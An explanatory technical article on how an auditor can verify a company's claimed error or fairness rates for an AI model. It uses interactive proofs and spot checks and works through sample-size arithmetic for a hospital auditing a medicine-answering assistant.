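# Verifying claims about AI models with an evaluator who is only partly trusted

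## What is being verified, and what would it cost without help?

Verified model evaluation is the problem of checking a statistical claim about an AI model when the party best able to support it also has reasons to misstate it. The owner of a model usually has the computing power and staff to test it at length. A regulator, customer or outside auditor has less of both, and wants to know whether the owner's figure is right without repeating the owner's work. The theory comes from the study in computer science of proofs in which one party questions another. A prover makes a claim and supports it with evidence but may cheat, and a verifier checks the claim, trusting only its own observations.

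In a lecture at MIT, *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) described the commercial version of the problem. A seller who collected the data and trained a model offers it for $1,000,000 and reports 80% accuracy on a validation set (a batch of test data). The buyer has to decide whether to accept, based on the reported number and a chance to try the model out.

Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and claims that 10% of the assistant's answers contain an error that a pharmacist would correct. A hospital group hires an auditor, who must either accept or reject the claim. The company is the prover and the auditor is the verifier. The model, the population of questions and the scoring instructions must stay fixed throughout. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) states that its guarantees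 do not cover a company that could swap in another model after learning the test questions.

### What an audit spends

Checking a single answer takes several steps, each of which takes time or money. The auditor samples a question of the kind patients ask, and someone runs the assistant on it. A pharmacist then has to spend time judging whether the answer is right. The pharmacist's verdict is the ground truth, the standard against which the output is judged. If the company is to help, the two sides also have to exchange questions and answers.

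Couteau and colleagues write x for the sample, M(x) for the model's output and φ(x, M(x)) for the score. They count running the model and scoring its output together as one evaluation, and treat drawing the sample as a separate cost. The scoring function φ can be a line of code that compares two numbers, but it can also stand for a panel of human labellers or a measurement in the physical world, in which case scoring may account for most of the cost.

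The separation matters because reducing one item can help a lot in one audit and not at all in another. Suppose a method needs just as many questions but far fewer pharmacist verdicts. It is a large improvement if patients' questions arrive by the thousand and pharmacists are scarce, but it doesn't help if a program scores the answers for free and a hospital's confidentiality rules make the questions hard to obtain.

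In black-box sampling, the auditor draws fresh inputs from a population, for instance by recording questions as patients send them, and has no control over the randomness that produced them. Treating these draws as independent is an idealisation, because in real data collection they rarely are. In chosen-randomness (or gray-box) sampling, the inputs come from a generator, a program that turns a random seed into a question. The parties can choose the seed and replay it, so two parties with the same seed get the same question without having to send it. A verdict based on generated questions applies to patients' questions only if the two are closely alike.

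### Accepting, rejecting and the gap between

No practical test can distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 10.01%. The company doesn't know its own rate that precisely either, because it also tested on a finite number of questions. So the auditor chooses two distances from the claimed rate in advance. If the true rate is within 1 percentage point of the claimed 10%, between 9% and 11%, the auditor should accept the claim. If it is more than 5 points away, below 5% or above 15%, the auditor should reject it. For true rates between these ranges, such as 13%, either verdict is allowed. The tolerance gap g is the difference between the two distances, here 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

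In general, write σ for the claimed rate, μ for the true rate, a for the largest error that the verifier must accept and r for the distance beyond which it must reject, so that g = r − a. A protocol then has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if μ is within a of σ and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if μ is more than r away from σ, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

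The probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 are conventions. Running the procedure 25 times with fresh randomness and taking the majority verdict reduces an error probability of 1/3 to about 4%, and further repetitions shrink it quickly.

Completeness concerns only an honest prover, meaning one that follows the protocol. This prover's workload counts against the protocol, because a protocol too demanding for the company to follow is useless. For soundness, Couteau and colleagues allow the cheating prover unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the model and the population. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because a company knows its own model far better than an auditor does, and a guarantee that relied on the company's ignorance would be hard to defend.

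Shafer's buyer might also want to know whether a much better model was available. Checking this is called PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. The verifier wants assurance that a model's error is within a small margin of the lowest error that any model in a stated class can achieve. With a margin of 2 points, a model with 80% accuracy passes if the best in the class reaches 81% and fails if the best reaches 95%. Completeness and soundness have the same form as in the hospital's audit, but the model is compared with the best in the class rather than with a number the company named.

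### Where the definitions came from

The two conditions date from *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), which describes proofs that a lecturer could explain in class while taking questions, as opposed to proofs written in a book. The prover has unlimited computing power, the verifier has limited computing time, and the verifier's questions depend on coin tosses that the prover does not see.

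One of their examples shows how such a weak verifier can check a claim made by a much more powerful prover. The claim is that a number x is not a square modulo m, meaning that no whole number, when squared, leaves the same remainder as x on division by m. For each coin toss, the verifier picks a random number s. It sends s² on heads and x·s² on tails, both reduced modulo m, and the prover has to say which way the coin landed. If the claim is true, the heads messages are always squares and the tails messages never are, so a powerful enough prover names every toss correctly. If the claim is false, both kinds of message are random squares, and even an infinitely powerful prover can only guess. After twenty tosses, a false claim has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The verifier has to trust the randomness of its own coins, but it doesn't have to trust the prover or even know who it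 is.

A verifier of this kind still has to read the whole statement under dispute, which is impractical when the statement includes a very large data set. In *Fast approximate PCPs* (presented in 1999, published in full in 2004), Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld considered a client who buys a computation from an unfamiliar company on the internet and will accept an answer that is close to correct. Such a client can often look at only a small part of the data. In one example, which is nearly an audit, a company gives advertisers a list of the machines that visited its website, and may have padded the list with fakes. The advertisers look up entries at random. If more than 5% of the list is fake, the chance that 59 random look-ups all turn out genuine is below 5%. In a spot check like this, the verifier evaluates a few randomly chosen items itself and compares the results with the prover's answers.

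*Interactive proofs of proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) gave the approximate proofs their present name. The verifier must, with high probability, accept every input that has the stated property and reject every input that is far from having it, while reading only a small part of the input. The paper showed that such proofs exist for a broad class of properties, roughly those that parallel computers can check fast. The verifier reads about √n of the n entries, which is on the order of a thousand entries out of a million.

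Couteau and colleagues applied the idea to model evaluation. Their "input" is, in effect, a table of a model's scores on every possible question, with 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The property is that the ones make up a stated fraction of the table, with each question weighted by how often it occurs.

### Which claims are rates

A fraction of ones looks like a narrow thing to verify. But many of the figures that people want from an evaluation are rates of this kind, or comparisons between a few of them. Suppose the auditor keeps a record for each sample, with the input, the output and whatever else is needed, such as the correct label or the patient's sex. Any yes/no rule applied to the record defines a rate, namely the probability that a random record gets a yes. The reductions that Couteau and colleagues work out come to this:

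| Claim | What the auditor counts | Rates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong outputs | 1 |
| Harm rate | Outputs that a judge marks as harmful | 1 |
| Average rating | Ratings that reach a randomly chosen threshold | 1 |
| Average-case robustness | Outputs that change when the input changes slightly | 1 |
| Calibration at one score | Records with that score; records with that score where the event happened | 2 |
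| Statistical parity | For each of two groups: members; members with a positive prediction | 4 |
| Equal opportunity | The same counts, only among people whose true label is positive | 4 |
| Equalized odds | The same counts, for positive and for negative true labels | 8 |

The average rating can be measured as the rate of yeses to a yes-or-no question. Suppose pharmacists grade each answer from 0 to 4. For each answer, we pick a threshold at random from 1, 2, 3 and 4 and check whether the grade reaches it. An answer graded 3 reaches three of the four thresholds, so it gets a yes with probability 3/4. The overall rate of yeses is therefore the average grade divided by 4.

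Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers the assistant gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The auditor estimates how often the assistant states 70% confidence and how often it does so with a correct answer, then checks whether the second rate is 0.7 times the first.

The fairness criteria need more rates because they compare conditional rates. Statistical parity requires a model to give positive predictions equally often in two groups. The share of positive predictions within a group is a ratio of two rates (members with a positive prediction, over all members), so comparing two groups takes four rates. Equalized odds makes this comparison twice, once among people whose true label is positive and once among those whose true label is negative, so it needs eight.

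The fairness criteria require a choice about how to measure the distance between two rates. If a model gives positive predictions to 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is only one percentage point, but the second group's rate is half the first's. Couteau and colleagues leave that choice open as a normative one, so an auditor has to make it before a tolerance gap means anything. Robustness reduces to a rate when it is defined as how often an output changes under a stated distribution of small alterations. This method cannot certify the stronger claim that no permitted alteration ever changes the output, because that claim is not a rate.

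### The auditor working alone

Suppose the company gives no help beyond access to the model. The auditor draws m questions, evaluates all of them, and computes the fraction of wrong answers. It accepts the claim if this fraction is within a + g/2 of the claimed value. In the example, the fraction must be within 3 points, or between 7% and 13%.

The verdict is right whenever the observed fraction is within g/2, here 2 points, of the true rate. If the true rate is at most 11%, the observed rate is then at most 13%, and the auditor does not reject it as too high. If the true rate is above 15%, the observed rate is above 13%, and the auditor rejects it. The same reasoning applies to rates that are too low. The auditor therefore needs only enough evaluations to make an error of more than g/2 unlikely.

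Hoeffding's inequality, which Couteau and colleagues also use inside their own proofs, answers that. For m independent yes/no outcomes, the probability that the observed fraction misses the true rate by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2mt²). Putting t = g/2 gives 2 exp(−mg²/2). Setting this equal to the error probability δ that the auditor will tolerate, and solving for m, gives

m = 2 ln(2/δ) / g².

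At δ = 5%, this is about 740 evaluations for g = 0.1, about 4,600 for g = 0.04, and about 74,000 for g = 0.01. If a pharmacist needs five minutes per answer, 4,600 evaluations would take about 380 hours, and 74,000 would take about three years of full-time work.

The number of evaluations needed depends more on precision than on confidence. Halving the gap g quadruples the number, while cutting the error probability from 5% to 1% at g = 0.04 raises it only from about 4,600 to about 6,600.

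These figures are somewhat higher than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible rate, including the noisiest case of 50%. For true rates of 15% and below, the normal approximation gives a requirement closer to 1,200 evaluations at g = 0.04. Even fewer are needed if the company claims that its assistant never makes a certain error. The auditor can then reject the claim at the first counterexample, so ln(1/δ)/g evaluations are enough, which is 75 for g = 0.04 and 300 for g = 0.01.

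Away from such extremes, quadratic growth is unavoidable. Each evaluation provides only on the order of g² information for distinguishing two rates that differ by g, so telling them apart takes on the order of 1/g² evaluations. Couteau and colleagues prove that this bound applies to the verifier's and the honest prover's evaluations combined, so a prover can relieve the verifier only by doing most of them.

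The same evaluated records can be used to estimate every rate in a claim, so adding rates increases the number of records needed only modestly. Allowing for eight possible errors means replacing δ with δ/8 in the formula, which raises the number at g = 0.04 from about 4,600 to about 7,200.

Claims about small groups take the most evaluations to check. Suppose 2% of the patients belong to some group and the claim concerns the error rate within it. The auditor could estimate how often a question comes from the group and also gets a wrong answer, then divide by 0.02, but dividing multiplies any inaccuracy by fifty. A gap of 0.04 in the group's error rate is a gap of only 0.0008 in the rate the auditor measures, and the formula then gives 11.5 million evaluations. If the auditor can see group membership before scoring, it needs to evaluate only about 4,600 questions from the group, though it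 still has to draw around 230,000 to find them. A generator that produces questions directly from the group would remove the need for those extra draws.

### Partly trusted, in what way?

An auditor who cannot pay for 4,600 pharmacist verdicts has to rely on someone else's verdicts. How much the auditor can rely on them depends on what might be wrong with them.

Once the company has seen which questions the auditor chose, it may lie, either by returning scores it never computed or by computing them properly and then altering the inconvenient ones. Soundness is the condition meant for this case. It is worth having because even an untrusted prover can cut the number of evaluations the auditor must run from order 1/g² to order 1/g.

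The company may also be honest and still score answers differently from the auditor. Two pharmacists can read the same answer about a dose and disagree over whether it needs correcting. Couteau and colleagues point out that such disagreement is especially common in judgements of safety, ethics and cultural appropriateness, where people dispute whether a ground truth exists. Precautions against lying don't resolve these disagreements and can do harm. An auditor who treats every mismatch as a lie will reject honest companies, so completeness fails even though soundness holds. The auditor has to allow for some stated amount of disagreement, which uses up part of the tolerance gap.

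A judge model, an AI model that grades outputs in place of people, may often be wrong without anyone intending it. Its errors can be biased, for instance if it tends to pass answers that sound confident. But because the errors aren't designed to defeat the audit, the auditor can have people label a modest number of the same answers, measure how the judge errs, and correct for it. This correction works only if the judge errs in the same way on the labelled answers as on the rest. A liar who knew which answers the auditor would label could defeat it by grading those correctly and lying about the others.

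Or the evaluator may have a rival that would gain from exposing it. The auditor can then question both and focus its own checking on the points where they disagree. Refereed learning is a formal version of this, in which two competing provers help assess models. Its guarantee depends on at least one prover being honest, so it does not apply if the two collude.

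## How many ground-truth checks does one untrusted prover save?

Working alone, the hospital group's auditor needed about 4,600 pharmacist verdicts to test the claim of a 10% error rate. If the company supplies a list of scores for the auditor to spot-check, the auditor needs about 370, and a small change to the rules reduces that to 185. The auditor doesn't have to believe anything the company sends. Couteau and colleagues treat this spot check as the baseline for their more elaborate protocols, which mainly shorten the messages and still need the same order of magnitude of evaluations.

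### The protocol

The tolerances stay as they were, with a = 1 percentage point, r = 5 points and g = 0.04.

1. The auditor draws m questions at random, here about 21,900, and sends them to the company in a fixed order.
2. The company runs the assistant on every question, has a pharmacist judge each answer, and returns the whole list of scores, with 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.
3. The auditor averages the reported scores. It rejects the claim if the average is more than a + g/2 from the claimed rate, which here means outside the range from 7% to 13%.
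4. The auditor picks k questions from the list at random, here about 370, and evaluates them itself. It rejects the claim if any of its scores differs from the company's.

If the claim survives steps 3 and 4, the auditor accepts it.

The company has to hand over every score before it learns which ones the auditor will recheck. Otherwise it could score those 370 properly and invent the rest. The auditor therefore needs private randomness for step 4, even if a public random process chose the questions in step 1. Rejecting at the first mismatch works only if the two sides' pharmacists never disagree. If they sometimes do, the auditor needs a different protocol.

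### Why the checks catch a liar

The proof needs the sample to be representative, meaning that the assistant's true error rate on the m questions is within g/4 of its rate in the whole population. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of questions that makes this true except with probability δ:

m = 8 ln(2/δ) / g².

A dishonest company can't influence whether the sample is representative, because that depends only on the questions and the model, which are both fixed before the company says anything.

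Write μ for the true rate in the population, y for the true rate on the sampled questions, w for the average of the reported scores and σ for the claimed rate. Suppose the claim is false, so that μ is more than r away from σ. Suppose also that the reported average passes step 3, so that w is within a + g/2 of σ. The distance from μ to σ is at most the distance from μ to y, plus that from y to w, plus that from w to σ. Rearranging gives

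|w − y| ≥ |μ − σ| − |y − μ| − |w − σ| > r − g/4 − (a + g/2) = g/4.

The last step uses r − a = g. Changing one score moves the average by 1/m, so to move it by more than g/4 the company must have falsified more than a g/4 share of the list. A random check misses the false scores with probability below 1 − g/4, and k checks all miss them with probability below (1 − g/4)^k, which is at most exp(−kg/4). To bring this down to δ, the auditor needs

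k = 4 ln(1/δ) / g.

If the assistant's true error rate is 16%, it gets about 3,500 of the 21,900 questions wrong. To bring the reported average down to 13%, the company has to pass off about 660 of those errors (3% of the list) as correct answers. The chance that 370 random checks miss all of them is about 1 in 80,000. The hardest case for the auditor is a true rate just above 15% and a sample whose error rate happens to be 14%. The company then needs to falsify only 1% of the list, and it goes undetected about 2.4% of the time.

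A company that reports nearly the right rate but skips some of the work will also usually fail the checks. If the true rate is 10% and the company evaluates only nine questions in ten and marks the rest correct, about 1% of its list is false. The reported average is a plausible 9%, but the auditor will find a mismatch about 97.5% of the time.

The company's list saves checks because the auditor can search for a false score instead of estimating the error rate. An auditor working alone finds many errors whether the true rate is 11% or 15%, and needs many checks to average out the random variation and tell the two rates apart. With the list, the auditor compares the company's score for each checked answer with the true score. These never differ if the company is honest, so a single mismatch shows that it is not. If g/4 of the scores on the list are false, the auditor finds one about every 4/g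 checks, or every 100 checks for g = 0.04.

A list that passes may still contain a few false scores. This does little harm when the claim is about an average, because false scores in 0.5% of the list can move the average by at most half a point. Claims about other quantities need a separate argument that a few errors do little harm. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) gives one for spot checks on claims about how a model's behaviour depends on its training examples. It proves that a limited number of undetected errors cannot spoil the estimate, which lets the verifier use about 1/ε² function evaluations instead of the order of 1/ε³, where ε is the accuracy wanted. A claim about the single worst answer on the list lacks this protection, because one false score could hide that answer.

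### What the auditor saves

The table allows a total error probability of 5%, split evenly between an unrepresentative sample and checks that miss a liar. The last column uses a stricter version of step 3.

| Gap g | Auditor alone | Company's evaluations | Auditor's checks | Checks with stricter step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 738 | 3,506 | 148 | 74 |
| 0.04 | 4,600 | 21,900 | 370 | 185 |
| 0.01 | 73,800 | 350,600 | 1,476 | 738 |

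With the errors split this way, the logarithms cancel and the auditor's workload falls by a factor of 1/(2g), so the company's help reduces the workload more when the claim is more precise. The factor is 5 at g = 0.1 and 50 at g = 0.01.

The stricter version rejects if the reported average is more than a + g/4 from the claim, instead of a + g/2. An honest company still passes, because if the claim is within a of the truth and the sample is representative, the honest average is within a + g/4 of the claim. A liar now has to falsify more than g/2 of the list rather than g/4, so half as many checks are enough. Couteau and colleagues use the looser threshold in one of their protocols and the stricter one in another. An auditor running a plain spot check has no reason to prefer the looser one.

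The company can reduce the auditor's share further by doing more work. If the sample is accurate to within t rather than g/4, and step 3 allows a distance of a + t, a liar has to falsify more than g − 2t of the list. With g = 0.04 and t = g/8, the company does about 87,600 evaluations and the auditor does 123. However large the company's sample is, the auditor still needs at least about 92 checks for this g, so quadrupling the company's work saves the auditor relatively few checks.

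These ratios overstate the saving when errors are uncommon. For true rates of 15% and below, the lone auditor needs about 1,200 evaluations, not 4,600. The 185 checks don't shrink in the same way, because they involved no random variation, so the saving in the hospital's audit is closer to a factor of six or seven. The company's 21,900 evaluations would likewise shrink to about 6,400. For small error rates, the lone auditor's workload grows roughly as μ/g², so the saving is on the order of μ/g and disappears when the gap g is as large as the rate μ. For a claim that the assistant never makes a certain error, the lone auditor needs 75 evaluations, which is fewer than the spot check requires.

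The total work goes up. In the table, the company does nearly five times as many evaluations as the auditor would have done alone, partly because its sample has to be accurate to within g/4 instead of g/2. At five minutes per verdict, the auditor's 370 checks take about 31 hours, while the company's 21,900 would take one pharmacist most of a year. This makes sense if the company can evaluate more cheaply than the auditor, would have tested the assistant on that scale anyway, or wants the certificate enough to pay for it. With black-box sampling, the auditor still has to collect all 21,900 questions.

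Election officials face a similar choice when they audit a count. In a ballot-polling audit, they draw paper ballots at random and tally them, as the lone auditor does. In a ballot-comparison audit, they compare randomly drawn ballots with the voting machines' records of how each ballot was read. The sample needed for a polling audit grows with the inverse square of the winner's margin, while the sample for a comparison audit grows roughly with the inverse of the margin. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) reports that polling samples become drastically larger at margins below 1%.

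The same paper also found that work outside the checks adds to an audit's time. Both kinds of audit need a manifest, which lists how many ballots are in each batch. In the paper's model of California with a 3% margin, replacing the usual manifest with a statistically certified one cut the time for a polling audit by a factor of about 27 and for a comparison audit by about 438. Preparing the manifest had evidently taken most of the time, and the reduction was larger for the comparison audit because it examines few ballots. An auditor of models who has reduced the pharmacists' work to 31 hours may likewise find that collecting the questions now takes longer.

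### What no protocol can avoid

Even a cleverer protocol can't get by with ten checks, let alone none. The proof gives the auditor two assistants that it has to tell apart.

Suppose the original assistant has a true error rate of 11%, so the auditor must accept the claim of 10%. An altered assistant behaves identically except on a randomly chosen set of questions, slightly more than 4% of the total, which the original gets right and the altered one gets wrong. Its error rate is just above 15%, so the auditor must reject the claim. A company selling the altered assistant can cheat by following the honest procedure with the original and sending those results. The auditor then receives exactly the messages an honest company selling the original would send, and can detect the cheating only if it happens to evaluate a question on which the two assistants differ.

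Those questions make up about 4.5% of those the original assistant answers correctly, so Q evaluations all miss them with probability at least about 0.955^Q. If the auditor accepts honest claims at least 95% of the time, it accepts the altered assistant with probability at least about 0.95 × 0.955^Q. Getting this below 5% takes at least 64 evaluations under any protocol, however many messages the two sides exchange. The spot check with the stricter threshold uses 185, so no protocol can reduce the number of evaluations by more than a factor of three.

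Couteau and colleagues prove that, in general, the verifier needs on the order of 1/g evaluations. With the conventional error probabilities of one third, the constant in their proof gives 1/(18g), which is less than two evaluations at g = 0.04. The theorem therefore establishes how the number of evaluations grows as g shrinks, but it is little help in deciding how large a particular audit should be. Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum (2025), in *Doubly Sub-Linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity*, had already used the same kind of cheating prover, which behaves honestly about a slightly different input, to show that their verifiers could not do better than 1/ε, where ε is the error to be detected.

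The limit on the combined work has a shorter proof. Suppose one auditor follows both parties' instructions, doing the honest company's evaluations as well as its own. By completeness, it accepts a true claim with high probability. It also rejects a false claim with high probability, because soundness holds against every prover, including one that follows the honest instructions. This auditor therefore tests the claim correctly on its own, which requires on the order of 1/g² evaluations. So the two parties together must do at least that many.

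In the protocol of Amir and colleagues, the prover divides the table of scores into blocks and estimates how many ones each block contains. The verifier picks a block at random, and they repeat the process inside it until a single entry remains for the verifier to look up. They run this whole procedure about 1/ε times, so the verifier needs on the order of 1/ε look-ups. The prover makes new estimates at every level of every run, so its workload grows as 1/ε³. Amir and colleagues asked whether 1/ε² was possible, and Couteau and colleagues showed that it is. The spot check achieves this because the prover evaluates one sample and never goes back to the full table. At ε = 0.04, this reduces the prover's workload by a factor of 25, ignoring constants.

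Amir and colleagues did use a plain spot check for another problem, where the claim is that a table with n entries contains each number from 1 to n exactly once. Working alone, a verifier looks up about √(n/ε) random entries, looking for a duplicate. Alternatively, it can ask the prover for the entries at a larger set of random positions. If the table has many duplicates, the prover must either reveal one or lie about several entries, and the verifier rechecks a few of the answers to find the lies. For a million entries and ε = 1%, a lone verifier needs about 10,000 look-ups, ignoring constants. If the prover makes 63,000, the verifier needs about 1,600. The verifier's work here keeps falling substantially as the prover does more, whereas for error rates most of the possible saving comes with the first sample of order 1/g².

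### Why an honest company must sometimes fail

The spot check can reject an honest company's true claim, because the 21,900 questions may happen to be unusually hard. A protocol that never did this would be fairer, but Couteau and colleagues show that this property, called perfect completeness, requires the two parties to evaluate a fixed share of the entire population of questions, however large.

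Suppose a protocol never rejects an honest company that correctly claims a 10% error rate, and again let one auditor play both parts. If the assistant actually makes no errors, the claim is off by 10 points, so the auditor must reject it at least two thirds of the time. In any run where it rejects, every answer it evaluated was correct. If it left at least 10% of the population unevaluated, another assistant could have an error rate of exactly 10% with all its errors among those questions. With the same random choices, the auditor would evaluate the same questions, see the same correct answers and reject a true claim. To rule this out, the auditor has to evaluate more than 90% of the population.

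*Hamming Weight Proofs of Proximity with One-Sided Error* (Arnon, Ben-David and Yogev, 2024) already gave this argument for a verifier with no prover. The extension to two parties shows that adding a prover who reads only a sample doesn't remove the problem.

The risk of rejecting an honest company can still be far below the 2.5% limit that the formula guarantees. If the company's true error rate is 11%, the stricter step 3 rejects it only if more than 12% of the sampled answers are wrong. With 21,900 independently drawn questions, the chance of that is about one in a million.

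Arnon and colleagues are more concerned about what a hostile party could do with the rare failures. Their example is Elon Musk's 2022 attempt to withdraw from buying Twitter, which involved a dispute over whether fewer than 5% of its daily users were spam bots. If some random choices make the verifier reject an honest proof, a buyer who finds such a choice could show it to a judge as evidence that the company lied. In the hospital's case, an auditor who wanted the claim to fail could skip that search, pick questions the assistant is known to get wrong, and call the selection random. An honest company therefore has good reason to insist on a say in how the questions are drawn.

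Arnon and colleagues avoid the problem with proofs in which the honest prover always passes. In one version, the verifier looks up only a single entry of the table. But the prover must read the whole table, which for Twitter would have meant classifying some 350 million accounts.

For a fixed benchmark, that tradeoff may be acceptable. Suppose the company's claim covers only a published list of 5,000 questions. The company can evaluate all 5,000, so there is no sampling error, and the auditor can require the reported average to be within *a* of the claim. To pass with a false claim, the company would then have to falsify more than a fraction *g* of the list. At *g* = 0.04, 75 random checks expose the falsification with 95% probability. An honest company with a true claim always passes if it and the auditor score answers the same way. However, the verdict covers only those 5,000 questions,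 and the hospital's patients will ask others.

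## Can a prover save the verifier fresh data as well?

The spot check reduces the number of answers the auditor has to evaluate, but not the number of questions it has to collect. At g = 0.04, the auditor rechecks only 185 answers but first has to collect 21,900 questions from patients. The company could supply questions from its own logs, but it could leave out the difficult ones. Couteau and colleagues prove that, for most claims about a rate in a real population, the auditor has to draw on the order of 1/g² fresh samples itself, however much the company helps.

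### Pretending that the population is different

The proof assumes that every question arrives with a mark showing whether the assistant gets it wrong, so the auditor never has to pay a pharmacist and only has to sample questions. Drawing a question is then like tossing a coin whose probability of landing on "error" is the assistant's true error rate.

Take a claim of 50%, with the same tolerances as before. If the true rate is 51%, the auditor must accept the claim, and if it is 59%, the auditor must reject it. A dishonest company whose true rate is 59% can behave exactly as an honest company would at 51%. It reports truthfully on any question the auditor sends, because the auditor can see the mark anyway. Where the honest procedure calls for questions of the company's own, it invents them by tossing a 51% coin. Its messages then carry no information about which population is the real one,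 and the auditor can tell the two apart only from its own sample. For that it needs at least

s = α(1 − α)(1 − 4δ)² / (2g²)

fresh samples. Here 2δ is the largest probability allowed for each kind of wrong verdict, and α is chosen so that both rates lie between α and 1 − α. The bound holds for any number of messages and evaluations, and even if the honest company can sample the population without limit.

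In the example, a 5% error probability means δ = 0.025, and α = 0.41 because 59% is 41 points below 100%. With g = 0.04, the formula gives about 61 samples. That is far too few for a real audit, so the theorem establishes how the number of samples grows as g shrinks, but not how many an auditor should collect. The proof compares rates that are 2g apart, which lowers the bound by a factor of about four, and its inequalities lower it by another factor of about seven. If we apply the same argument to rates of 51% and just above 55%, the best statistical test would need about 1,700 samples.

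For the hospital's claim of 10%, the formula gives 25 questions and the sharper calculation gives about 760. An auditor working alone could also test the claim with about 760, so the company's help saves no fresh questions. (The earlier figure of 1,200 allowed half as much error in each direction.) The spot check needs several times more fresh questions than the lone auditor.

A prover can save samples when the claim is about something other than a rate. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate how many different questions patients ask, out of N possible ones. Without a prover, the auditor needs roughly on the order of N samples. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) describes a 2022 result by Herman and Rothblum in which an exchange of two messages with an untrusted prover reduces this to about √N. For a million possible questions, that is on the order of a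 thousand samples instead of a million, ignoring logarithmic factors. A rate has only two outcomes, error and no error, so the number of samples needed comes entirely from the precision g and there is no large N to reduce.

### Claims of almost no failures

The bound goes to zero as the rates approach 0 or 1, because it contains the factor α(1 − α). It is therefore consistent with the fact that testing a claim that the assistant never makes a certain error takes only about 300 answers without that error, at a gap of one percentage point. The table uses the same gap for claimed rates above zero. It allows a 5% chance of error in each direction and considers only true rates above the claimed one.

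| Claimed rate | Rate to reject | Fresh samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 570 |
| 10% | 11% | 10,200 |
| 50% | 51% | 27,000 |

In the second row, the auditor accepts if it finds at most two failures.

A prover has almost nothing to contribute to a claim of no failures. An honest company would return a list of zeros, which the auditor could have written itself, and the auditor would still have to look for a counterexample. The test without a prover also never rejects a company whose assistant makes no such errors. This does not contradict the earlier proof that an honest company must sometimes fail, because that proof concerned rates well away from 0 and 1.

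But 300 clean answers only show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. If the error is a fatal dose, the hospital may want assurance that it happens less than once in 10,000 answers. That takes about 30,000 clean answers, and no prover can reduce the number of evaluations below the order of 1/g.

### A generator that both sides can replay

The cheating company in the proof succeeds because the auditor knows the population only through its own draws. If the questions come from a generator with a replayable seed, the auditor can look up any part of the population. We can imagine a table with one row for every possible seed, showing the question that the seed produces and a 1 if the assistant gets it wrong or a 0 if it doesn't. The share of ones in this table is the assistant's error rate on generated questions, so the problem is again to check the share of ones in a long list.

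The auditor can specify a sample without generating it. Couteau and colleagues specify a large sample with two random numbers, u and v, by setting the j-th question's seed to u·j + v in a suitable finite arithmetic. The company generates all the questions, runs the assistant on them and reports the scores. The auditor generates only the questions it rechecks. In the hospital's audit, the auditor runs the generator about 185 times instead of 21,900. In general, the number of runs grows as 1/g instead of 1/g².

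The short description makes more work for the company. Seeds produced this way are independent in pairs but not all together, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. Chebyshev's inequality does apply, but it is weaker and requires about 100,000 questions to keep the chance of an unrepresentative sample at 2.5%.

The saving also depends on being able to replay the generator exactly. A generator that calls a hosted language model fails this requirement if the model's wording changes between runs.

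### One audit set for many auditors

If ten hospitals each hire an auditor, the company has to evaluate ten separate samples. With a generator, it can do the work once, as long as nobody can steer the choice of questions. Couteau and colleagues propose the following procedure.

1. The parties fix the assistant, the generator, the scoring rules and the tolerances. They also fix a rule for turning a public number into seeds, and name the future event that will supply the number.
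2. The event takes place. It could be a lottery draw, or the output of a random beacon such as the League of Entropy, which publishes fresh random strings at regular intervals.
3. Anyone can now compute the seeds and generate the same questions. The company runs the assistant on all of them and publishes the scores.
4. Each auditor privately picks some items at random and evaluates them.

The company must commit to a version of the assistant before the draw, because otherwise it could train the assistant on the questions. It also must not be able to choose among several draws, because it would pick the one on which the assistant happened to do best. A lottery is a good source of randomness because anyone able to rig it would profit more from winning the lottery than from cheating on the evaluation.

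The same questions can serve several criteria. To represent k rates at once, except with probability δ, the audit set needs

m = 8 ln(2k/δ) / g²

questions. With δ = 2.5% and g = 0.04, that is 21,900 for one rate, 32,300 for the eight rates in equalized odds, and 44,900 for a hundred rates. The company can store the assistant's answers and reuse them, but a criterion that needs a new human judgement still incurs the cost of that judgement for every answer.

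Each of the ten auditors makes 185 checks and has at most a 2.5% chance of missing the falsification. If the hospitals want at most a 2.5% chance that any of the ten misses it, each auditor has to make about 300 checks. Adding auditors doesn't protect against an unrepresentative audit set, though, because they all use the same questions. If those questions are unusually easy, all ten can reach the same wrong verdict.

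A similar arrangement is possible with real patients' questions if one trusted party collects and publishes them. Couteau and colleagues consider this a much less reasonable assumption, because everyone then has to trust whoever collected the questions.

### What a certificate on generated questions is worth

All of this establishes the assistant's error rate on the generator's questions. Whether that rate is close to the rate among patients depends on how much the two populations differ. The usual measure is total variation distance, τ, which is the largest difference between any event's probability in one population and its probability in the other.

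A plain rate, such as the assistant's error rate, is the probability of an event, so it differs by at most τ between the two populations. If the auditor has verified that the error rate on generated questions is within 5 percentage points of the claimed 10%, and τ is 0.02, the error rate among patients is within 7 points of the claim, or between 3% and 17%.

Rates within a group are more fragile. Write c for the group's share of the generated questions and p for the share that both come from the group and get a wrong answer, so that the group's error rate is p/c. Write c′ and p′ for the same shares among patients. Then

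p/c − p′/c′ = [(p/c)(c′ − c) + (p − p′)] / c′.

Both differences on the right are at most τ in size, and p/c is at most 1, so the numerator is at most 2τ. If the group makes up at least β of the generated questions, it makes up at least β − τ of the patients' questions. The two error rates therefore differ by at most 2τ/(β − τ), the bound Couteau and colleagues give. For τ = 0.02 and β = 0.05, this bound is 1.33. Two rates can never differ by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for a group that makes up 5% of the generated questions.

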